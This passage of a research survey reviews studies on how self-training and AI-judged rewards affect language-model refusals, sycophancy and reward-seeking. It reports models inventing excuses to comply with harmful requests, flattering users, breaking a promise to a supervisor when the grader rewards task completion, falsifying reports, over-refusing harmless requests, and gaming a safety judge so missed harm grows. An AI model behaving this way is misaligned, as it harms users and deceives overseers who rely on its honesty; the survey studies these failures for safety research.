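*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether longer prompts could explain such results. The researchers gave agents memories of harmless tasks only, and GPT-4o's attack success rate on BrowserART, a set of harmful web tasks, rose from 37% to 51%. When they replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, the rate was 38%. The content of the memories therefore mattered, probably because they all described how to carry out a task rather than decline one. Adding memories of refusals reduced harm but made the agents refuse more harmless tasks.

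### Recognizing harm and complying anyway

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) found a failure in nine models that developers had trained to reason about mathematics, code or science. This failure is different from forgetting which requests are harmful, which training on harmless material could cause. Most of the models had learned at least partly by imitating worked solutions, so the finding is evidence about reasoning training in general, not about self-training.

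The models gave harmful replies to fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT's 313 prompts before reasoning training and to 60–95% afterward. In many cases, a model's reasoning identified a request as illegal or dangerous but then included an invented excuse to help. When asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, for example, one model began outlining a plan after reasoning that the user might be "a security professional trying to test defenses", though the user had mentioned no such purpose.

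Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. GPT-5 found it in 20–60% of the harmful cases, depending on the model, so it explains only some of the failures. The models could still recognize harm. When asked directly, the three that Yong and Bach tested this way labeled 95–99% of the same prompts unsafe.

To test whether the excuses had any effect, the researchers measured two patterns in a model's internal activity, one linked to complying and one to seeing a request as harmful. After an excuse, the compliance measure rose by 3.1 and the harm measure fell by 2.9. The researchers then had the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer contained an excuse, leaving all the earlier reasoning unchanged. Both measures barely moved after the rewritten sentence. Artificially strengthening the harm pattern after an excuse brought back refusals.

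A small amount of safety training prevented most of the damage. Adding 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the 1,000 science and mathematics examples used to train one model, s1.1-7B, raised its refusal rates above 95% without reducing its reasoning ability. The excuses still occurred in about 37% of the model's safe replies, but it usually refused anyway.

### Evidence that refusals can survive

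*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) found more reassuring results for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Like Absolute Zero, this method rewards answers that a program can check, but people supply the problems. The average share of harmful replies fell by 3.2 percentage points across six models trained this way and five sets of harmful prompts, but rose by 24.8 points in two models trained to imitate worked solutions.

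The average hides differences between models. The next table shows the share of harmful replies on the largest set, 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails.

| Starting model | Training task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | Mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B, base | Mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B, base | Mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
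| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | Code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | Mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, instruction-tuned | Mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |

Harmful replies decreased only in the two runs that started from the very unsafe Math model. They increased in the other four, although only the 32-billion-parameter model's increase is clearly larger than sampling error. For models that people might deploy, the evidence supports a small loss of safety better than no loss.

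Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect no loss. Suppose the model can follow various lines of reasoning in reply to a request. Let $s$ be the chance that a given line ends safely, $g$ the chance that it earns the reward, and $b$ the strength of the KL penalty. Full optimization then changes the average safety of the replies by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}, \qquad w = e^{g/b},$$

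where the covariance and the average are taken over the original model's lines of reasoning. If safety and success are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same.

This result treats each request separately. A mathematics reward is zero for every reply to a question about burglary, so $w$ is the same for every line of reasoning and the formula predicts no change. The theorem assumes that training on mathematics does not affect replies about burglary, but it might, because the model uses the same weights for both.

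The KL penalty for the 7-billion-parameter models had a strength of 0.0001, even weaker than in Agarwal and colleagues' runs, so stopping training early probably did more than the penalty to limit drift.

### What might reconcile the results

The training method explains much of the disagreement. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four instruction-tuned models on the same mathematics and coding tasks using different methods. They measured 15 kinds of behavior, including refusals and resistance to jailbreaks. Training on imitating solutions changed the scores by an average of 5.0 points, up or down, compared with 1.5 points for reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues' comparison on self-written coding problems is consistent with this.

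A KL penalty can also reduce drift. When Elcock and colleagues added one to imitation training in two of the models, the average shift fell from 4.7 points with no penalty to 2.3 points with the strongest. The penalty reduced improvements as well as losses. It is not always necessary, since Khattar and colleagues saw little change in jailbreak resistance after majority-vote training on mathematics alone without one.

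Differences in measurement also account for some of the gap. Yong and Bach counted an attack as successful at 2 on a harm scale from 1 to 5, so their failures can include replies that a classifier with a higher threshold for harm would accept. Liu and colleagues counted refusals, while Cho and colleagues counted harmful replies. A model that starts giving safe advice instead of refusing would look worse only when refusals are counted.

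None of this fully explains why refusals fell by about 25 points in Liu and colleagues' experiment but hardly changed in Elcock and colleagues'. Both used reinforcement learning on small instruction-tuned models. One difference is that the models in the first experiment wrote their own training problems. Those problems could have drifted toward material that weakens refusals, or the self-training runs may have changed the weights more. Training the same model with the same settings on human-written and on self-written problems could distinguish between these explanations.

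### The argument that a closed loop must lose its safety

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem does not come from any particular training method. It claims that a group of AI agents cannot keep improving itself and stay safe while isolated from outside correction.

Their argument compares the agents' outputs with an ideal distribution, $\pi$, which gives each possible output the probability it should have by human standards of safety. In each round, the agents generate $N$ samples, possibly filter them by their own standards, and train to imitate what remains. The group is isolated if, once its current state is known, the ideal has no further influence on its next state. Writing $\Theta_t$ for the state after round $t$, isolation implies

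$$I(\pi; \Theta_{t+1}) \le I(\pi; \Theta_t),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much the agents' state reveals about the ideal. Without outside correction, this information cannot increase.

The next step concerns rare safe behavior. If a certain kind of safe output has probability $p$, the chance that it is missing from all $N$ samples is $(1-p)^N$. With 10,000 samples and a probability of 1 in 10,000, that chance is about 37%. The authors then assume that when such outputs and everything similar are missing, their expected probability in the next round is at most

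$$(1-\eta)\,p + r_N,$$

where $\eta$ is a fixed rate of decay and $r_N$ is a remainder. As safe behaviors fade, the agents either produce more unsafe outputs or settle into a narrow range of safe ones. Both move them away from the ideal.

### Where the inference fails

The information inequality allows a loss but does not require one, because its two sides can be equal. It also concerns the information about safety in the agents' state, not how the agents behave. Yong and Bach's models, for example, complied with most harmful requests even though they could still identify them almost perfectly.

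The claim that safety must decline therefore depends on the decay assumption. Under that assumption, the probability can stay the same if the remainder $r_N$ is as large as $\eta p$. The assumption also doesn't specify what counts as similar. Refusals of burglary requests might persist because the agents keep refusing fraud requests, or even because nothing in their coding practice changes the relevant weights. Elcock and colleagues found small shifts after reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, which suggests that behavior missing from training does not always fade quickly.

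Random sampling alone does not produce a steady decline either. If the agents exactly reproduce the frequencies in their samples, the expected frequency of a behavior stays the same. In the example above, the rare behavior disappears 37% of the time, but this is offset by the other cases, where its average frequency rises to about 1.6 times what it was. Behavior that disappears completely cannot return, so rare behaviors tend to die out over many rounds, but this applies to unsafe behavior too. If a group of agents refuses 99.99% of harmful requests, harmful answers are the rare behavior and the more likely to vanish.

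Under this argument, a collapse into refusing everything is also a loss of safety, because the ideal includes useful answers. The argument therefore predicts some kind of drift, not necessarily more successful jailbreaks. The formal result is that isolated self-training "typically" moves away from the ideal once parts of the safe range have become rare, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title, where safety is "always vanishing".

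Wang and colleagues ran two self-improving systems built on Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds, one using reinforcement learning and the other using memory. Attack success rose in both. In the reinforcement-learning system, the average harmfulness of replies under attack rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. They did no matching run with outside correction, so the experiment does not establish that isolation caused the decline in safety. They also give examples of agents encouraging one another's dangerous posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but they do not compare those agents before and after training.

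### Whether a fixed outside judge escapes the argument

If a fixed outside judge's verdicts carry information about safety that the agents' current state lacks, the judge breaks the isolation condition and the impossibility result no longer applies. Wang and colleagues themselves propose an outside verifier that would remove unsafe material before the agents train on it.

Escaping the theorem does not guarantee safety. The judge will not correct mistakes it shares with the starting models, and a steady bias in its verdicts can also cause drift. A filter would also have done little for Absolute Zero, because the self-written coding problems contained nothing harmful to remove. To preserve refusals, training would have to include harmful requests, and the judge would have to score the replies. Yong and Bach's 50 examples suggest that a small number of these requests might be enough.

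A frozen copy of the starting model could partly replace an outside judge. Liu and colleagues identified a "safety circuit", less than 2% of a model's internal features, that strongly affected refusals. During self-training, they penalized changes in those features relative to the starting model. They report that this preserved refusals better than adding a reward from a safety model.

Such a system can remain closed in Wang and colleagues' sense if the frozen copy counts as part of its state. Because the copy never changes, the system as a whole keeps all the information about safety that it had at the start. Whether the trained model still acts on that information depends on how well the penalty works.

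## Sycophancy when AI feedback sets the reward

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with a user when it should correct or resist them. The model might praise a weak poem because the user likes it, or abandon a correct answer because the user doubts it. Agreement can earn reward when a person or a model judges the replies, but not in self-training on code, where a program checks the answers.

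Sycophancy could make a model refuse too little or too much. The model may drop a justified refusal when the user repeats the request or claims a good reason for it, or it may refuse too often if it was trained to please a cautious judge. Both effects are inferences, because the main experiments on how training produces sycophancy measured agreement with mistaken users or deference to a grader, not refusals.

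The closest evidence on how models respond to insistent users concerns answers to questions. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, challenged five AI assistants with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The assistants often gave up correct answers, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 newer models on messages that invite unwarranted agreement. The models gave in to 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of messages from users who seemed open to it. A user who argues with a refusal applies similar pressure, but a model may be less likely to give up a refusal than a factual answer.

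### What human raters reward

Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause of sycophancy in the human comparisons that developers use to train assistants. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted the human choice in 71.3% of held-out pairs.

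Matching the user's beliefs was one of the features that best predicted which reply raters preferred, though no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favored truthful replies. In a separate test, both people and preference models (reward models trained on comparisons) sometimes chose a well-written reply that confirmed a user's mistake over one that corrected it.

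The researchers then optimized replies against the preference model used to train Claude 2, which was trained partly on human judgments. Some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also tried best-of-N sampling, which generates N replies and keeps the one with the highest score. The selected replies were less truthful than those selected when the preference model's input also included a request for truthful answers. The preference model could therefore score truthful replies above sycophantic ones, but did not do so reliably without that request.

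Later work weakens the idea that people simply reward flattery. In Anthropic's data, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta found that the preferred reply was more agreeable than the other in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. The difference was smaller in votes from Chatbot Arena (28.4% against 19.8%) and almost absent in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries (15.8% against 14.3%). They also checked whether each user's claim deserved agreement, and much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right.

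The preference for agreeable replies also depended on the raters and their instructions. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favored the less agreeable one.

### When training increases agreement

A slight preference for agreement in the labels does not always make the trained model more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition under which it does. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees with probability $p$ before training and $p'$ after it. With a KL penalty of strength $b$, full optimization gives

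$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0},$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/b}$ over the original model's agreeing replies, $m_0$ is the same average over its correcting replies, and $r$ is a reply's reward. Agreement grows exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The earlier drift formula, with its multiplier $e^{d/b}$, is the special case where all replies of one kind earn the same reward.

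With a strong penalty, the condition is that agreeing replies earn a higher average reward. If the penalty is weak, a few very high rewards can outweigh a lower average. Suppose the model agrees half the time and every agreeing reply earns 1. Nine in ten corrections earn 0 and the tenth, which is excellent, earns 3, so corrections average 0.3.

| Penalty strength $b$ | $m_1$ | $m_0$ | Agreement after training |
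|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.22 | 1.08 | 53% |
| 2 | 1.65 | 1.35 | 55% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.91 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 41.24 | 15% |

Light training makes this model more sycophantic, but heavy training makes it less so because the model learns to give the excellent correction. The opposite can happen if a few flattering replies receive exceptional rewards. Heavy training can then increase agreement even when corrections score better on average.

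The rewards depend on the labels. If the reward model fits the raters' preferences exactly, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting replies equals the average log-odds that raters prefer agreement. This average can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is terrible and wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds is −0.09, so corrections earn a slightly higher reward on average.

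Shapira and colleagues checked the prediction on three public reward models trained on human comparisons. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies agreeing with the user's mistake and 64 correcting it. The agreeing replies earned a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of questions. On those questions, best-of-N sampling made replies more sycophantic as N grew, and on the others it made them less so. The two sets of replies came from different system prompts, so part of the reward gap could reflect style, such as a more encouraging tone.

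### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from growing is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; b\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right).$$

In the example with $b = 2$, the penalty is 0.40 and holds agreement at 50%. With $b = 1$ it is zero, because training already reduces agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among policies that agree no more often than the original model, the penalty produces the one closest to the result of ordinary training.

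The penalty keeps sycophancy from increasing but doesn't reduce what the original model already had. It also requires a detector that recognizes agreement and a way to tell when the user is wrong. A policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors, for example by using selective framing to endorse a claim.

The proposal remains theoretical, but Papadatos and Freedman had already tested a similar one in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a small classifier to recognize sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity and subtracted its score from the reward. They then asked a model to comment on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. Best-of-N sampling with the original reward made the comments depend more on the user's opinion, but with the corrected reward they depended on it less.

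The derivation works for any yes-or-no behavior, so $p$ could also be the chance of refusing a harmless request or of giving in when a user disputes a refusal. A penalty might be easier to apply to over-refusal than to sycophancy, because models recognize plain refusals well and many datasets mark which requests are harmless. Shapira and colleagues did not test this extension of the mathematics.

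### When a model supplies the labels

The optimization step of the argument uses only the scores, so it holds whatever the source of the reward. In self-judged training where the judge changes, this step applies to each round separately, with new values of $m_1$ and $m_0$ for each judge.

The step from labels to rewards also applies in principle when the judge's preference probabilities replace the raters'. The average log-odds then measures the judge's bias toward agreement. If the judge's scores are used directly as rewards, as in many GRPO runs, this step is not needed.

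Very confident judges weaken it, however. When the reward model fits the labels only approximately, Shapira and colleagues guarantee that a bias toward agreement carries over to the average reward only if the bias exceeds

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average error in the fitted probabilities, and all the probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With an error of one percentage point and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the threshold is a log-odds of 0.11. If the probabilities run from 1% to 99%, it rises to 1.01, which corresponds to preferring agreement 73% of the time. Judges that reason before choosing often produce such extreme labels, as Bai and colleagues found with Constitutional AI. A smaller bias may still reach the reward, but the theorem no longer ensures it.

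The main difference with AI feedback is the reason for the bias toward agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that human raters may favor agreement because it feels supportive or because they share the user's misconception. The first reason doesn't apply to a model judge, but a model can share the misconception. This risk is probably greatest when the judge is a copy of the policy.

Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for using feedback from models or explicit rules, which could avoid human raters' biases. But they deliberately left reward models trained on AI feedback out of their experiments. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), however, found that model judges favored sycophantic replies about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

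Written principles do not necessarily remove the bias either. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to preferences that Google's Gemma expressed while following Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet the reward model scored replies higher the more sycophantic they were. The researchers could see and change this preference, which an ordinary reward model would have hidden, because theirs scored replies on named qualities.

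### Experiments with AI labels

Papadatos and Freedman come close to comparing AI labels with human labels. They ran best-of-N sampling on replies from OpenChat-3.5, using two reward models. The comments on poems became less sycophantic when selected for high scores from Starling-RM, which was trained only on AI labels, and more sycophantic when selected for high scores from UltraRM, which was trained on a mixture of human and AI labels.

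The result suggests that AI labels can be the safer choice, but the reward models also differed in size (7 against 13 billion parameters) and in training data. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that the smaller model may have been too weak to learn a preference for sycophancy. The model that labeled its data was also sycophantic. When Starling's developers used reinforcement learning instead of best-of-N, the resulting model was slightly more sycophantic than OpenChat-3.5, the model they started from. A clean test would train the same reward model once on human labels and once on AI labels for the same pairs.

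Bhattacharjee and colleagues kept the source of the labels the same and changed the judge's instructions. They chose 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophantic replies. Claude Opus, whose instructions did not mention sycophancy, turned each value into a scoring rubric. Even so, the rubric for supportiveness penalized replies that "challenge the user's position", and one for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

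They then trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO for 1,000 steps under each rubric and under a paired rubric that favored the opposite of the value. After training, the models agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages under the original rubrics and 36.9% under the opposite rubrics. The rate was 37.9% with a neutral judge. The gap between paired rubrics grew throughout training, from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250, 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at the end.

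This is direct evidence that optimizing for a model judge can make sycophancy build up, though the effect was small. Without any training, placing a short profile of the user before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points in the 14 newer models. The researchers had also picked the values to produce an effect, and 20 randomly chosen values gave gaps in both directions.

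A judge whose rubric penalizes challenging the user would probably also score a refusal below a compliant answer, especially after the user has argued for the request. A rubric that emphasized caution could lead the judge to score the refusal higher. The experiment did not measure either effect. It also followed single training runs rather than successive rounds with an updated judge. No published experiment appears to track sycophancy over rounds of self-judged training.

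### Siding with the grader

A model can also learn to do whatever its grader rewards, even when the user or developer wants something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that follows the developers' wishes.

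Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model follows the preferences of the grader or of OpenAI's leadership by changing what it believed those preferences were. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and the leadership prefers double ones. A second copy learned the reverse. If both copies use the marks the grader supposedly prefers, the model is following the grader. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how models behave, so the copies had no examples of behavior to imitate.

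They applied this method to four checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that trained for capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional EU law. The results changed much less across checkpoints when the documents described a conflict between any two of the other three.

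In another test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then either break the promise or fail the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
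| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so most of the difference came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. With that belief, it kept its promises even though leadership supposedly preferred a finished task. Its honesty depended largely on what it thought would score well. The same pattern appeared in a test that tempted models to falsify reports.

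Højmark and colleagues found that none of the other explanations they considered, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, accounted for the trend. But the trend comes from a single run, and the fictional grader checked code instead of judging refusals. The coding-style measurements also discarded any attempt without a valid solution, including refusals.

If safety training had the same effect, a model would refuse as often as it expected its judge to reward. It might refuse too much when it expected the judge to favor caution, and drop justified refusals when it expected no one to score them. Its refusal rate in a recognizable safety test would then be a poor guide to its behavior in use. Researchers could test this directly by giving models documents that make opposite claims about whether a grader rewards refusals, then comparing how often the models refuse.

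### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model involved feedback from users. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. The account is an early assessment and includes no experiment that isolates the effect of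 the ratings.

Under Shapira and colleagues' condition, a modest change in weighting could have such an effect. Suppose corrections score 0.5 points higher than agreement on the primary signal, while agreement scores 1 point higher than corrections in user ratings. If user ratings make up 30% of the total reward, corrections still lead by 0.05. At 40%, agreement leads by 0.1, and even light training will make the model agree more. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights. Adding an AI judge to an existing mixture of rewards could tip the balance in the same way.

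OpenAI did not catch the problem in testing, and none of the tests it required for release measured sycophancy. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company launched the update anyway. The trial relied partly on the kind of user approval that the update had been trained to win, so it had much the same weakness as an evaluation that reuses the training judge.

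OpenAI's account gives no refusal rates, so it does not show whether the update also made the model quicker to abandon a justified refusal. Its safety tests focused on harm by malicious users, and a model could pass them and still encourage an ordinary user to do something reckless. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behavior, even when user trials look good.

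## Refusals scored by a separate judge

Refusals can drift even when the judge is a separate model with fixed weights. Experiments with such judges show that the form of a reward, and not only its source, affects refusals.

### From a written policy to a reward

OpenAI's early approach was to ask the judge only small questions. Mu, Helyar and colleagues objected in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) that Constitutional AI's general principles let the judge decide what counts as harmful. Vague instructions had also caused problems with human annotators, some of whom ranked replies about self-harm higher if they included a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries.

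The researchers wrote a policy that gives each sensitive request one of three treatments: a brief refusal, a gentler refusal for people who may harm themselves, or an answer. They then broke the policy into 21 yes-or-no statements about a reply, called propositions, such as that it contains a short apology, criticizes the user or includes disallowed content. A language model, the grader, checks one proposition at a time, and its probability of answering "yes" becomes a number $\phi_i$. The reward for a reply is

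$$R = R_{\text{help}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i,$$

where $R_{\text{help}}$ comes from a reward model trained on human comparisons of helpfulness, and the weight $w_i$ determines how much each proposition counts. The sum also includes five combined grades, such as "ideal".

To set the weights, the researchers generated four replies to each training request. For a request that calls for refusal, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed ones and a harmful answer. Whenever one reply should rank above another, the loss is

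$$\max(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{worse}} - R_{\text{better}}).$$

If the better reply scores 2.0 and the worse one 1.4, the loss is 0.4. The loss falls to zero when the better reply scores at least one point higher. The same words can therefore gain reward as a reply to a would-be burglar and lose it as a reply to a shopkeeper.

All of this depends on assigning each request the right type of response. In training, an automated classifier made these assignments, and human labels matched 85% of its "answer" labels and 90% of its "brief refusal" labels. Training may therefore have rewarded the model for refusing some harmless requests.

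The grader was a large model trained only for helpfulness. It stayed fixed, but it came from the same developer as the policies it scored and was as large as the largest of them, so it was more like them than like an independent judge.

### What a weak grader gets wrong

Mu and colleagues tried graders of four sizes. In the table, a ranking error means that a flawed reply scored above the ideal one.

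| Grader | Propositions judged correctly | Ranking errors, requests to refuse | Ranking errors, requests to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% | 5.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 68.1% | 0.9% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 74.8% | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Large | 93.6% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

When the researchers trained a policy with each grader, larger graders reduced over-refusal but left safety about the same. This may be because even the smallest grader usually ranked the ideal refusal first when refusing was right, but got a third of the comparisons wrong when the model should have answered. A weak judge can therefore look adequate to a developer who tests it only on harmful requests.

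Accuracy on a single proposition can also mislead. The extra-small grader was right 5.6% of the time about whether a reply stated an inability to comply, and the small grader was right 94.4% of the time. Those figures add up to 100%, as they would if the extra-small grader answered "yes" for every reply and the small grader answered "no". The small grader's high score may only mean that few replies in the test contained such a statement.

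### Human labels that taught a model to refuse everything

For comparison, Mu and colleagues trained a model on human safety labels for the same requests. Their first version refused every harmless request in the evaluation. Only a third of the human comparisons for such requests included a low-ranked refusal, so the reward model was trained on about three times as many good refusals as bad ones. It gave refusals and helpful answers almost the same score. Safety data made up only 1% of its training set.

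The researchers repaired the data by adding a bad refusal to every comparison for a harmless request, then trained again. Team members rated the resulting replies without knowing which model had written each one.

| Training | Replies without disallowed content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety labels (repaired) | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

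The rule-based model was slightly less safe but refused far fewer harmless requests. It had an advantage because its reward penalized each unnecessary refusal directly, whereas the human labels were first used to train a reward model. Adding the rule-based reward to the human-trained reward model cut over-refusal by 16 percentage points in a medium-sized policy.

Mu and colleagues also tested the two models on 198 harmless XSTest questions. The model trained on human labels refused 4.5% of them and the one trained with rule-based rewards refused 0.5%, so XSTest alone would have shown only a small part of the difference between the models.

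The main runs used equal numbers of requests to refuse and requests to answer. Changing that ratio or the weight of the reward shifted the balance between safety and over-refusal, even with the same grader. With one set of hand-chosen reward weights, a medium-sized policy refused 9.7% of harmless requests and gave disallowed content in 3.8% of replies. Multiplying those weights by ten raised the refusal rate on harmless requests to 12.3% and lowered the rate of disallowed content to 1.4%. The earlier odds formula predicts changes in this direction, since a larger reward gap has the same effect as a weaker penalty.

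### A commercial judge as the reward

Jev, a judge from the company TypeSafe, returns only a probability. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested it before and during training. They counted a verdict as confident if Jev gave it a probability of at least 93%.

On replies that people had labeled, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful ones and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard missed about as many when the researchers set aside the same share of verdicts as uncertain. Of the 30 harmful replies Jev passed, Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 and WildGuard missed 16. If the errors were independent, Llama Guard 3 would have missed only about three of them. Raising the confidence threshold to 99% reduced the misses to 1.9% of harmful replies, but 63% of all replies then counted as uncertain and would have needed a second judge.

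The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on 12,000 prompts. Each prompt's label in the dataset determined whether Jev scored the reply for harm or for refusal. On harmful requests, the reward was 1 minus the probability that the reply was harmful. On harmless requests, which made up 60% of the prompts, it was 1 minus the probability that the reply was a refusal. A second version added Jev's helpfulness score on harmless requests. A third, run only on Llama, turned the harm probability into a yes-or-no verdict.

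Each post-training cell gives the results of two runs that differ only in random seed. The last column gives the win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions.

| Model and reward | HarmBench attack success | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench (hard) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before | 28.7% | 8.0% | 28.7% | 50% |
| Probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 6.0%, 7.2% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
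| Yes or no | 16.3%, 16.7% | 4.8%, 2.8% | 9.0%, 24.0% | 27.5%, 33.9% |
| Probability and helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 6.8%, 8.0% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |
| Qwen, before | 24.0% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 50% |
| Probability | 5.3%, 4.7% | 10.0%, 20.8% | 47.8%, 76.9% | 16.8%, 19.7% |
| Probability and helpfulness | 2.7%, 11.7% | 24.4%, 10.4% | 70.2%, 26.6% | 44.1%, 46.5% |

The plain probability reward made both models much less helpful. On a harmless request, any reply that did not refuse earned the full reward, even if it had little substance. Llama's average answer shrank from 444 tokens to 183 in one run and 283 in the other. The helpfulness score fixed this problem for Llama and mostly fixed it for Qwen. The improved answers were still shorter than the original ones, so length does not explain the wins.

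Over-refusal is harder to explain. Jev had no confident false alarms, and the reward penalized refusals on most of the prompts, yet Qwen refused more harmless OR-Bench prompts in all four runs. One plausible cause is that refusing a harmful request almost always scores well, and because the weights are shared, reinforcing those refusals also makes Qwen refuse harmless requests that look similar. The increase could also come from a difference between judges, since Jev scored refusals in training and Qwen3Guard counted them in the evaluation. Lee, Moon and colleagues list over-refusal as an open issue.

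Small experiments can mislead because results vary between seeds. Qwen with the helpfulness score ended at 70.2% over-refusal in one run and 26.6% in the other, with the same judge, prompts and settings. Results also swung within runs. One of the Llama runs that finished at or below 3.3% attack success had been at 11.0% a hundred steps earlier. In another run, where GPT-4o mini gave yes-or-no verdicts on harm, attack success fell from 73.0% at step 100 to 1.7% at step 200.

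### Harm that collects where the judge is blind

A policy could satisfy Jev by writing fewer harmful replies or by writing harmful replies that Jev misses. To tell these apart, the researchers labeled the replies to harmful prompts with Qwen3Guard, which was not used in the reward. The table compares the first 50 training steps with the last 150 for Llama. The third figure is the product of the first two, apart from rounding.

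| Reward | Replies that were harmful | Share of those that Jev confidently passed | Passed harm, as a share of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, run 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Probability, run 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 12.5% → 32.1% | 1.74% → 1.30% |
| Yes or no, run 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
| Yes or no, run 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10.3% → 30.2% | 2.00% → 3.74% |

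With the probability reward, training reduced the harm that Jev detected faster than the harm it missed. Total harm fell, but missed harm made up a growing share of it. The amount of missed harm fell in all 11 runs with this kind of reward, clearly in seven of them. With yes-or-no verdicts, it rose in both runs. HarmBench would not have revealed this increase, because attack success still fell well below its starting level.

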